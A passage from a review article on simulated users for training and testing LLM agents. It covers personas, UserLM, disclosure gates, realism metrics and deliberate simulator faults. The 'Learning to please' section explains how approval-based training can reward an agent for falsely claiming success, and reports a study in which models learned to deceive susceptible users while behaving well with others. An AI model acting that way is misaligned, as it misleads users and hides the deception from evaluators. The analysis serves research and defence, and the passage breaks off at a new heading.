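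The memory systems mostly did better than the memoryless model on the other kinds of task, but they also stored the documents needed for the tasks, so the difference can't be attributed to learning from feedback alone. The simulated user also had the reference answer or the grading criteria, so its comments could reveal what an answer needed to score well, which few real users could do.

The main experiments also used fixed feedback, which Ai and colleagues collected once, on the original model's answers, and gave to every system in batches. A system that had already stopped making a mistake would therefore keep receiving complaints about it. The researchers ran the full loop, in which each system got feedback on its own latest answers, only with the systems fast enough to finish within a day.

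### A critic who sends the answer back

*Small Agents, Big Gains* (Ping, Chen and Huang, 2026), a paper from Amazon, uses written criticism to produce training data for a shopping assistant. One language model plays a shopper with a mission, gaps in its knowledge and a table of what it still has to decide. A second acts as the shopping agent, which searches for products and presents them. A third acts as a critic and checks each of the agent's replies against written rules, with help from programs that catch problems such as invalid links.

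If the critic rejects a reply, the conversation pauses at that turn. The critic writes step-by-step instructions for fixing the reply, and the agent tries again with all the criticism it has received so far. The shopper sees only the final attempt. Formatting errors disappeared quickly, while factual errors, irrelevant answers and forgotten context took more attempts to fix.

Ping and colleagues then trained a smaller model on the accepted replies, and afterward on pairs of accepted and rejected replies to teach it to prefer the accepted ones. On a separate set of conversations written by experts, it scored 28.3% higher on helpfulness than a model of the same size trained on the company's earlier data. The best large model trained on the earlier data scored 18.7% higher than that same baseline, and the small model can handle eight times as many requests as the large one on the same hardware.

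The test's rules were independent of the critic's, which makes it less likely that the small model merely learned to satisfy the critic. However, an LLM judge did the grading. Also, in the first stage of training, the earlier shopping data consisted of single exchanges, so some of the gain probably comes from learning from whole conversations, with or without a critic.

### Training against two kinds of simulated user

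None of these experiments tested whether people found the improved system better. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training several copies of one assistant, each with a different simulated user, and having 283 people compare the resulting assistants.

They describe the user as the environment's *transition function*. In reinforcement learning, this function gives the probability of the next situation after an action. In a conversation, it is

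$$P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = (o_t, a_t, u_{t+1}),$$

where $o_t$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply and $u_{t+1}$ is what the user writes next. Everything uncertain about the next situation is in $u_{t+1}$. The simulator therefore determines which conversations the assistant ever experiences. A role-playing model reacts in much the same way each time, so the assistant practises on a narrow range of conversations. Real users misread replies, change their wording and get annoyed, and the assistant then has to deal with situations for which it has had no practice.

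The assistant was a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. All the main simulators ran on the 14-billion-parameter version of the same family:

- *Role-player 1* followed a prompt that told it to act as a user with a given aim.
- *Role-player 2* did the same, but the first message of each conversation came from a real user.
- *Role-player 3* also had a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience.
- *The fine-tuned simulator* had learned to predict users' messages from about 269,000 real conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its conversations also started with a real user's message.

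Conversations ran for up to five user messages. Two LLM judges, who knew the user's aim, scored each whole conversation, and the training algorithm made high-scoring behaviour more likely. The judges, the algorithm and the starting model were the same every time.

In the human test, each participant wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. After every message, they chose the better reply and continued from it, for at least five turns. At least 90 people compared each pair:

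| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player 1 against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator against trained with role-player 1 | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player produced no improvement that people could notice, while training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest but clear one. Participants often described the simulator-trained assistant as personal and attentive to context, although some found it too long. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained with the role-player, but often found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points.

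It's less clear how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning, because role-player 1 invented its opening messages while the fine-tuned simulator started from real ones. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, the assistant trained with role-player 1 beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons. Real opening messages alone raised this to 59.9%, and varied manners to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator reached 68.4%, so better role-playing closes nearly half of the gap on this test. Suh and colleagues tried only the weakest role-player with people. WildBench's requests also come from WildChat, which may favour a simulator trained on the same source.

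The choice of simulator also matters most in writing tasks. On WildBench, the advantage over role-player 1 was 12.9 percentage points in creative writing but was not statistically significant in maths or coding, where success depends more on getting the right answer. A coding agent therefore shouldn't be expected to reach a 58% win rate, especially since none of these assistants used tools.

### The same assistants with unfamiliar users

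Suh and colleagues also paired every assistant with every simulator. The scores are the judges' averages, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-player 1 | Trained with role-player 2 | Trained with role-player 3 | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player 1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player 2 | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
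| Role-player 3 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to talk to than others. The second fine-tuned simulator was trained on later WildChat conversations with other models, and none of the assistants had trained with it.

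A developer who trained and tested with role-player 1 would see a 20-point gain and no reason to collect human data, since the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scores only 0.2 points higher. That difference is about 5 points when either of the other two role-players plays the user in the test, and almost 10 when the fine-tuned simulators do. Suh and colleagues also compared the assistants trained with role-player 2 and with the fine-tuned simulator. The gap widened with every turn when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but stayed flat when role-player 2 did.

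Even simulators it had not trained with overstated the assistant's improvement, though. The assistant trained with role-player 1 scored 12 points higher than the untrained one with both fine-tuned users, yet people had no preference between the two assistants. The human test covered only writing, which might explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that training and this table used the same judges, so an assistant that had learned to score well with them would keep its advantage with any user. On WildBench, which used three different judges, that assistant had only a small lead.

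### Bigger simulators

The fine-tuned simulator worked better when it was built on a larger model. Assistants trained with its 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions beat the untrained assistant on WildBench in 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons, respectively. Nearly all of the gain came from the increase from 14 to 32 billion parameters. The larger versions also predicted what real users wrote better.

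For role-player 3, Suh and colleagues report no significant benefit from stronger models, though their figures allow for a small one. The assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter role-player won 53.3% of comparisons (confidence interval 50.6% to 56.0%) against the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter role-player of the same generation. The corresponding figure for the fine-tuned simulators is 56.8%. Size seems to help both, but it is a poor substitute for human data. The assistant trained with even the smallest fine-tuned simulator won 67.9% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, compared with 63.3% for the one trained with the largest role-player.

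### Learning to please

So far the worst outcome has been wasted training. An agent can also learn to get approval by deceiving the user. Take an agent that has failed to change an order. If it admits the failure, the simulated customer approves of the session with probability $a$. If it claims success, the customer approves unless they notice, which happens with probability $c$. Training on approval favours the false claim whenever

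$$1 - c > a.$$

A simulated customer who can't see the order database will rarely notice a false claim, so $c$ is close to zero and lying improves the agent's grade. The agent can learn to lie without anyone intending it, as long as it occasionally makes a false claim during training and gets a better grade for it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would have looked fine. Having another model filter out bad replies during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

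The simulated users were susceptible by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real customers. It does show that agents trained this way find such a weakness if there is one. Suh and colleagues cite the result as an example of the risk of optimising for any imperfect reward. As precautions, they took their reward from judges who knew the user's aim, rather than from the simulated user's approval, and used different judges to score WildBench. They measured quality and preference but not deception, so we can't tell from their study whether a more realistic simulator makes manipulation less likely. Greater realism might even make manipulation more likely if the simulator reproduces real users' gullibility.

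A database check removes the incentive in the example, but it offers no protection for work without a checkable result, such as advice.

### Keeping the final test separate

The simplest defence is to test the agent with a simulator that wasn't used to train it. This second simulator should be built differently and based on different human data, because changing the prompt for the same model isn't enough. In Suh and colleagues' table, switching from one role-player to another revealed only half of the weakness that the fine-tuned simulators did. The judge should change too, for the reason given above.

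Testing an agent on new tasks will show whether it has learned details specific to the training tasks, such as which orders the shop allows it to cancel. It won't reveal a habit that works on the simulated user in every task, so a developer also needs to test with an unfamiliar simulator. If the team keeps choosing versions by their scores on the same new tasks and simulator, these gradually become part of the training. It is better to save one set of tasks and one simulator for the final test.

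Simulators also go out of date as the agent improves. The people in WildChat were reacting to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a much-changed assistant may steer conversations into situations missing from the fine-tuned simulator's training data. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and continuing for only a turn or two, so that errors have less time to build up. But an assistant can't learn the value of a clarifying question if the conversation ends before the answer becomes useful. They also suggest periodically collecting new human conversations and retraining the simulator on them.

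People should make the last comparison, as they did for the dialogue system that trained on 60,000 simulated conversations in 2007. A smaller expected gain requires more participants. With a little over 90 people per pair, Suh and colleagues had a margin of error of about 4 points, enough to confirm a win rate of 58%. Confirming 52% would require a margin below 2 points, which takes more than four times as many people, or roughly 400 per pair. Few teams can afford that after every improvement round. But a team can run many rounds with simulated users and then have people compare the final agent with the original one, when the accumulated gain should be large enough for a few hundred people to detect.

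## Making simulated users more like real ones

A simulator's habits can carry over into any agent that trains with it, so it would help to correct them in the simulator. Researchers have rewritten the simulator's prompt, restricted what the simulator may reveal, and trained new models on messages from real users. Most of these changes make simulated users more lifelike by at least one measure, but several also make them worse at conveying the task.

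### Why assistants make poor users

Developers train chat models to give complete, well-organised answers and to be agreeable. Users mostly do the opposite, sending short, incomplete messages because typing takes effort and adding details when the reply shows that something is missing. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can stop a model from behaving like an assistant.

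In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question in about 61% of 2,000 cases. In another test, the assistant offered to help with something else, and GPT-4o abandoned its question in 29% of cases. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on both (20% and 11%), so a model that is better as an assistant can still be worse at simulating users. Some real users would also guess or change the subject, but neither test includes a human rate for comparison.

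Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the same tendency inside a model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They sampled 720 real conversations and had the model reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. Each time they recorded its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes on the way to each word. The average difference gives a direction,

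$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\big(h(d,\text{user}) - h(d,\text{assistant})\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of conversations and $h(d,\text{role})$ is the activation at the start of the reflection on conversation $d$. This direction points away from most typical assistant traits, especially being accommodating and cooperative, although the relationship is modest. When Jeong and colleagues added it to the activations while the model wrote, its requests became shorter and more casual. An LLM judge's rating of how user-like they were rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5.

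The same steering also made the simulated user too quick to leave. In a set of conversations where every real user had stayed for eight turns, it tried to leave early in 67%, up from 48%. In maths tutoring, it exaggerated the behaviour described in the students' profiles by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with the real students. Steering therefore makes a model behave less like an assistant without making it behave more like any particular user.

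### Written personas

Most developers will try changing the prompt first. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. They compared this persona with the standard prompt on the same 50 customer-service tasks:

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
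| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Messages expressing doubt | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The persona was less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt twice as often as people did. It also used less emotional language, although the prompt had asked for frustration. More than half of the fall in the User-Sim Index comes from the error-reaction dimension, where a few rare words strongly affect the score, so the index probably overstates how much realism was lost. The higher calibration error is more worrying for an evaluator, but 50 tasks give only a rough estimate of it. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues call this a small initial experiment and don't rule out that a better prompt could work.

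Models also differ in how much they exaggerate written directions. Some of τ-bench's original instructions include directions for the customer to be upset or insistent, and *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) compared six simulators with and without them. Told "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B added stage directions such as sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. With the directions, GPT-5-mini's average message grew from 514 to 1,218 characters and its rate of frustration words rose from 2.1% to 16.7%, whereas GPT-4o barely changed. The same instruction therefore tests the agent differently depending on the simulator. Removing the directions raised the agent's average success on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%, but made almost no difference on airline tasks.

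RealUserSim replaces invented directions with descriptions of real people. GPT-4o wrote profiles of 7,275 WildChat users based on their conversations. Suh and colleagues also used WildChat to fine-tune their simulator. Each profile has up to 15 commands with examples from that user's messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, with the example "hmm i think the older people". The example shows how strong the habit is, which should make the model less likely to exaggerate it.

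Zhu and colleagues then simulated 600 real conversations with and without profiles, removing any example that came from the conversation under test. A GPT-4o judge compared the simulated user with the real one on five aspects. Profiles raised the overall match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched in about 93% of cases with or without them, while the average for the other four aspects rose from 7% to only 33%.

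On τ-bench, adding real profiles lowered the agent's success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, averaged over the six simulators. Zhu and colleagues see this as realistic friction. But one simulator produced both extremes, a gain of 7.3 points in one domain and a loss of 15.5 in the other, and chance could explain either average. Some of the new failures weren't the agent's fault. In one task, the customer is supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. With a hesitant person's profile, the simulated customer agreed to cancel on the first attempt, so the agent failed.

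*RealUserSim* describes a user's style with commands, while *Back in Style* (2026) specifies it as rates, such as how often the user hedges or uses emoji. Rates make the persona easier to check because a program can count these features in the simulator's messages, but matching the persona didn't guarantee that the messages sounded natural.

### A population of simulated users

Even a perfect copy of one person would give an evaluator little information about everyone else, so *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) searches automatically for whole sets of personas. A short program has a language model write up to ten personas for a task, such as a distracted commuter and a sceptic who worries about privacy, and appends each to the simulator's usual prompt. Another model repeatedly edits the program, and the search keeps the versions that produce the best conversations.

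The score has two parts. A classifier estimates how likely each conversation is to come from a human, based on 19 features such as message length and pushback. The other part checks whether the personas cover the range of real users. Each conversation becomes a point with 19 coordinates, and for a set of human points $H$ and simulated points $F$, the error is

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\min_{f \in F}\lVert h-f\rVert + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\min_{h \in H}\lVert f-h\rVert.$$

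The sum over $H$ grows when some real users have no simulated counterpart, and the sum over $F$ grows when simulated users don't resemble any real user. In the earlier example, each real customer is either always polite or never polite. A simulated customer who is polite half the time is far from all of them, while using one persona of each kind reduces the error to zero.

Chopra and colleagues also measured how close the average behaviour was to people's, using the four behaviour dimensions of the User-Sim Index:

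| Tasks | Default simulator | Personas from one prompt | Evolved personas | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 35.1 | 37.2 | 76.5 | 87.8 |
| Airline and retail | 57.1 | 48.9 | 74.5 | 93.4 |
| Coding | 41.8 | 54.6 | 60.2 | 75.9 |
| General chat | 37.3 | 33.0 | 49.7 | 81.4 |

Asking a model for ten personas at once did worse than using none on two of the four sets. The evolved personas did better on all four, although the search had optimised features much like those in the table. In a blind test, which gives more independent support, sixteen annotators judged the user to be human in 80.4% of cases with evolved personas, 80.0% with real people and 46.5% with the default simulator. The evolved population also came closer to the spread of human behaviour, overlapping with the human distribution by an average of 79% across the features, compared with 56% for the default simulator.

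The personas in RealUserSim and the evolved population are written as text. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) instead compresses real conversations into a learned numerical representation, then converts that into commands for the simulator. It can generate new users by sampling from the representation, so it isn't limited to copying the people in the data.

Chopra and colleagues also trained one agent on conversations with the default simulator and another on a mixture of default and evolved users. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of its tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other. They report a relative improvement of 23%, but the absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points, and with about 120 chats per agent, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 12 points. The mixture-trained agent did more clearly better when the two were compared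 within the same tasks, with about twice the odds of success. It also took fewer unwanted actions (10.2% against 18.6%). These results are encouraging but need to be confirmed in a larger study.

### Making the agent earn information

A persona can describe a guarded user, but the model then has to judge when to open up. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule for this. The agents it evaluates are companions that offer emotional support, and each simulated user has a list of things to say, ranging from plain facts through feelings to deep vulnerabilities. A *disclosure gate* tracks a level from 0 to 4 and holds back each item until the agent has earned the level it requires. The deepest items require level 4.

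| What the agent's reply does | New level |
|---|---|
| Accurately reflects a feeling | At least 2 |
| Makes the user feel safe, from level 2 or higher | At least 3 |
| Earns deep trust, from level 3 or higher | 4 |
| Continues in the same supportive way, or rushes into advice | Unchanged |
| Says something bland | At most 1 |
| Touches a sore point, judges or lectures | One lower |

After a judgmental reply, the simulated user also becomes guarded about the subject that was coming up, so the agent may not hear about it even after regaining the level. The user may withhold even unlocked items. Otherwise the agent could collect everything by going through the levels in order. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has an odd consequence at level 4, where a bland reply lowers the level by three and a lecture lowers it by only one.

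Liu and colleagues ran this rule as a program when they generated conversations to train the simulator. During an evaluation, the trained model has to apply the rule itself, using the list and definitions in its prompt. To test whether the gate matters, they removed the gate information from the training data and ranked 12 companion systems again. The ranking changed more than it did when they reran the original simulator with a new random seed, but the systems' scores showed no detectable change. When they prompted GPT-5.1 to play the user instead, the ranking hardly changed, but every score rose.

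The released simulator's results had a correlation of 0.993 with the published ranking of *CompanionBench* (2026). Because that benchmark uses the same gate, the correlation shows only that the simulator can reproduce the benchmark, not that real people would rank the systems the same way.

Testing an agent that changes orders requires a simpler gate on what the simulated user reveals. Ivan Hernandez, for instance, could mention his condition about the gift card only after the agent says that it can't cancel a single item. This would address early disclosure, the most common fault that Jain and Sandhu found. But the rule could no longer let the user withhold information indefinitely, because some tasks are impossible if the customer never gives an order number.

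### Training on real users' messages

Naous and colleagues trained a model on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. GPT-4o summarised each user's aim in general terms, because a model given every detail merely repeats it and a model given no aim can't be directed towards a task. The trained model also learned to produce a stop marker where the real user had left.

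The resulting model, UserLM-8B, avoided answering its own question in 94% of tests, while GPT-4o failed most of the same tests. Training worked better when it started from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, than from a model already trained as an assistant. Of the assistant models, the larger one was worse at predicting real users' words after training, with a perplexity of 27.3 compared with 18.5 for the smaller one (lower is better).

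As the assistant on 65 maths and coding tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they had no human sessions on these tasks to compare it with. UserLM-8B conveyed only about 76% of the necessary information, against 85% for GPT-4o, and added demands of its own much more often (43.8% against 1.1%). One demand was to name a function "rabbit", which could make a correct program fail a test that expects another name. Some of the 17-point drop may therefore come from UserLM-8B describing the tasks badly.

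The problem is worse in customer service, where a single wrong detail changes the result. This is consistent with the poor instruction-following that Xuhui Zhou and colleagues saw in UserLM-8B and similar models. General chat logs contain few users with a fixed order number, a fallback plan and a condition about refunds.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tries to teach a simulated user both how real users write and why they write that way. The model first trains on ordinary conversations, then on ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which real users reported why they had sent each message and what they thought of the reply. It learns to write a thought, hidden from the agent, before each message. Reinforcement learning then teaches it 13 awkward behaviours found in ThoughtTrace, such as hiding a criterion, gradually shifting the goal or refusing to answer a clarifying question. The model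 gets a reward for showing the behaviour naturally, at a sensible moment and without contradicting the task, and loses reward for announcing it.

The 9-billion-parameter version scores 94.0 on RealUserSim's comparison with real conversations, and Claude Opus 5 scores 80.6. The gain comes mainly from how the simulated user paces the conversation and shares information. The model's lead is much smaller on SOUL-Index, a broader test of simulation (65.7 against 64.9), and it had trained on the environments from that family of tasks.

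On τ-bench, Phan and colleagues also find that a GPT-5.5 agent passes 82.4% to 84.4% of the tasks with each of three leading general models as the user. With the simulators they trained, its pass rate stays within 10.3 points of the 63.6% they report with human users. But Xuhui Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with a GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that number, some of the gap comes from the newer agent's greater ability, and a simulator that comes close to 63.6% may be making the agent fail too often.

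They also trained one agent with MIMESIS and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both with nine other simulated users. Over eight environments, the agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 and the one trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine simulated users, which is good evidence that its gains weren't specific to one simulator. But Suh and colleagues' assistant, which was trained with a role-player, also did better with unfamiliar simulators, and people still didn't prefer it.

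Using the simulator's private thoughts as training feedback raised the average to 31.1. A coaching model turned each thought and the user's next message into a note on how the agent could have replied better. The agent then learned to favour the words that these notes made more likely. It did not receive notes during the tests.

### Reactions to a bad agent

A simulator learns from conversations with existing agents but has to react to new ones. *ConvApparel*, a Google Research study by Meshi and Goldman (2026), tests whether simulators can do this. The researchers randomly assigned participants to shop for clothes with either a helpful AI agent or one that misread keywords and searched badly. The dataset has over 4,000 conversations, and participants reviewed each turn and reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been.

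The researchers built three simulators from Gemini models. One had only general instructions, one also received similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. For the main test, the two simulators that used human data were given data only from sessions with the good agent, and then interacted with the bad one. This *counterfactual* check tests how a simulated user behaves in a situation missing from its data.

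The simulator given only instructions stayed polite and patient. The other two simulators expressed noticeably more frustration and rejected more recommendations, as people did. Their wording still made them easy to recognise, and a trained classifier identified nearly all the simulated conversations.

A profile can cause the opposite error, the lasting anger that Hengguang Zhou and colleagues warned about. Suppose that a user complains in a share $u + r_A$ of messages to agent A, where $u$ is a personal tendency and $r_A$ is a reaction to that agent. A profile from this session alone can't separate the two and records the whole amount as the person's character. With agent B, the simulated user's complaint rate is then wrong by

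$$(u + r_A) - (u + r_B) = r_A - r_B.$$

If the real user complained in 40% of messages to A but would complain in only 10% of messages to B, a simulated user that keeps the 40% rate complains to B 30 percentage points too often. This error is largest when B is much better than A, so the evaluation hides the improvements it should detect.

RealUserSim is vulnerable to this problem because 66% of its users contributed only one conversation. Its profiles also apply other traits in settings where they don't fit. In technology conversations, adding a profile lowered the match on technical knowledge from 99% to 89%, partly because a command to use technical terms accurately made some simulated users sound too expert. One remedy is to state in the profile what triggers a behavior. For example, one of Zhu and colleagues' commands is "Request additional examples or options when unsatisfied", so a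 satisfied user need not ask for more. Kim and colleagues' intent models record such triggers for requests. Evaluators could also reverse the ConvApparel test by building the simulator from sessions with the bad agent and checking whether the simulated users are calmer with the good one.

### Rewards for passing as human

Copying a person's exact words is a poor training target, since the same person could have written many other messages. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a simulator when an LLM judge, given the real user's history, can't tell its reply from one that user might have written. According to language models and people, this worked better in ordinary chats and Reddit discussions than training the model to match the actual reply.

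Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, had much less success with LLM judges. Their model, UserLM-2.0, starts from a version trained on real users' messages and then learns from the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}).$$

Quality is zero if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and one otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's sub-goals that the simulated user conveys. Naturalness is one if a small classifier labels the simulated user's messages as coming from a real user. Termination gives a bonus if the simulated user ends the conversation after conveying every sub-goal, and a penalty if it leaves earlier.

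The simulator soon learned to exploit a fixed classifier by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so Gul and colleagues retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. With the retrained classifier, 71.8% of conversations fooled at least one of three detectors, compared with 42.0% without any naturalness reward. The other naturalness rewards did worse than no reward, with 11.3% for the fixed classifier and 14.0% or 24.5% for an LLM judge, depending on how it scored the conversations. Wang and colleagues' judge may have worked better because it scored single replies and had access to the user's history.

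Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it fools at least one detector, conveys at least 80% of the task, ends properly and has none of the basic faults:

| User | Share of the task conveyed | Fools a detector | Valid | Valid, 1 sub-goal | Valid, 7 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 21% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% | 35% | 0% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% | 50% | 0% |
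| Suh and colleagues' 14B simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% | 56% | 1% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% | 91% | 13% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% | 88% | 82% |

The two GPT models convey most of the task but rarely sound like a person. UserLM-8B and Suh and colleagues' simulator sound more natural but leave out over a third of the task. UserLM-2.0 does better on both, but the test for sounding human is easy, since a simulator only has to fool one detector out of three. One of the detectors was trained specifically on each simulator's output, and it gave UserLM-2.0 an average probability of only 9.4% of being human. The version before reinforcement learning got 25.3%, so reinforcement learning also left patterns that a specialised detector can find.

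### Realism against exact instructions

Conveying 80% of a task may be enough in a chat about holiday plans. In τ-bench, if a simulated customer forgets one of five requirements, the agent will probably fail the database check. Real customers also forget things, and a good agent might ask about them, but τ-bench's pass-or-fail scoring doesn't adjust for what the customer forgot.

Realistic variety also makes tests harder to repeat. On the same set of maths and coding tasks, conversations with UserLM-8B ranged from 2.1 to 6.7 turns, compared with 4.0 to 5.4 with GPT-4o as the user. Evaluators want to capture some of this variation, but it means they need more sessions to tell whether a new agent is better or just had easier users.

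An evaluator could run a lifelike simulator several times and keep only the valid sessions. UserLM-2.0 is cheap enough for this, at an estimated 11 cents per 100 valid conversations, although a task with seven sub-goals would take about eight attempts for each valid one. But the filter can distort the comparison between agents. An agent that asks good questions draws more of the task out of the user, so the evaluator keeps more of its sessions, while many of the failures of an agent that never asks are discarded. Filtering only on faults that the agent couldn't have caused, such as a false order number, would be safer.

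UserLM-2.0 has been trained only on chats without tools or files, and Gul and colleagues say the lack of varied recordings of people working with agents is an obstacle to going further. A simulator that follows its instructions closely is still the better choice for a test that accepts only one final database state, even if it sounds artificial. To learn how an agent copes with vague or impatient customers, an evaluator needs a more lifelike simulated user and a grading method that accepts more than one outcome.

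## Testing a simulator before relying on it

Several studies described so far include a score for simulated users, such as the User-Sim Index or SWE-Together's Intent Coverage. A team could use such a score to choose a simulator, but only if the score falls when the simulator gets worse. Hengguang Zhou and colleagues tested this by damaging a simulator on purpose.

### Ten deliberate faults

The test started with an ordinary simulator, running on GPT-5.6 Terra, that had a profile of the real user and could read the files in the workspace. The simulator replayed a recorded session, then replayed it again with one part of its set-up damaged and the same agent, opening message and starting files. A useful metric should score the damaged replay lower. Two replays of one session also differ by chance, so the comparison needs many pairs.

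Some of the ten faults come from earlier papers, and others from the researchers' own replays. One real user wanted a house-hunting app for Kenya, chose the name HomeZoo in the third message and asked about deployment later. In the replay, the undamaged simulator gave the name, the software to use and the hosting plan in reply to the agent's first question. The front-loading fault makes a simulator give such details this early in every session.

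The last three columns show which faults the metrics from earlier work detected:

| Fault | What the damaged simulator does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one chosen agent's errors and praises it more warmly | no | no | no |
| Grudge | Stays dissatisfied with any agent, because its profile treats anger at the old one as a trait | yes | yes | yes |
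| Approving broken work | Accepts results despite errors or missing parts | yes | no | no |
| Early stop | Gets half as many turns as the real user took | no | no | yes |
| Front-loading | States all requirements in the first two messages | yes | yes | yes |
| Changed goal | Steers towards a similar but different product, such as a case analysis instead of a court petition | no | yes | no |
| No constraints | Has no list of the user's hard requirements | no | no | yes |
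| Changed style | Writes formally, bureaucratically or in terse lower case | yes | no | yes |
| Changed language | Switches to Chinese in English sessions and to English in all others | yes | yes | no |
| Co-debugging | Diagnoses bugs and proposes fixes | yes | yes | yes |

A suite of metrics detects a fault if at least one of its metrics gives damaged replays a reliably lower score, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the average drop lies above zero. For metrics that describe whole groups of users, the researchers drew 200 random samples of 100 sessions each and required a lower score in at least about 97.5% of the samples.

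By this rule, SimulatorArena's metrics detected six of the ten faults, VISTA's detected five, SWE-Together's detected six, and the User-Sim Index detected none. Hengguang Zhou and colleagues built a new suite in response, and it detected all ten.

The index's zero detections make it look worse than it is. Its score was lower for the changed style in 91% of the draws and for co-debugging in 86%, which is the right direction but not often enough to count as a detection. It also relies on word counts chosen for customer-service chats, while these sessions produced apps, games and documents. The detection rule also favours suites with many metrics. Eight independent metrics that measured nothing would have an 18% chance of "detecting" any given fault, compared with 2.5% for a single metric. The new suite has eight main metrics, although most of its detections are too clear to be due to luck.

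Between them, the older suites (SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together) detected every fault except favouritism, so a team that uses one would gain a lot by adding the other two.

### A simulated user with a favourite agent

Favouritism is hard to detect because the simulated user keeps the real user's goal, requirements and style. Each message is plausible on its own, since real users also praise good work and overlook small errors. Detecting it requires comparing how the simulated user treats different agents, but most older metrics score one session at a time.

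Favouritism made the ranking of agents based on SimulatorArena's ratings slightly worse. Kendall's rank correlation with the reference ranking fell by 0.03, but the confidence interval just included zero. In the new suite it fell by 0.04, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08. The two drops are very similar in size, although only the second interval excludes zero. In a ranking of nine agents, swapping two neighbours changes the correlation by 0.056, so both drops amount to less than one swap on average.

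The difference was clearer when the researchers used the scores to separate damaged groups of sessions from undamaged ones. They measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen undamaged group scores higher than a randomly chosen damaged one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they damaged all the sampled replays that involved the favoured agent, the new suite's ranking metric reached 0.99 and the best older metric reached 0.64. When they damaged only a tenth of those replays, the new metric fell to 0.55.

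### Faults that raise the score

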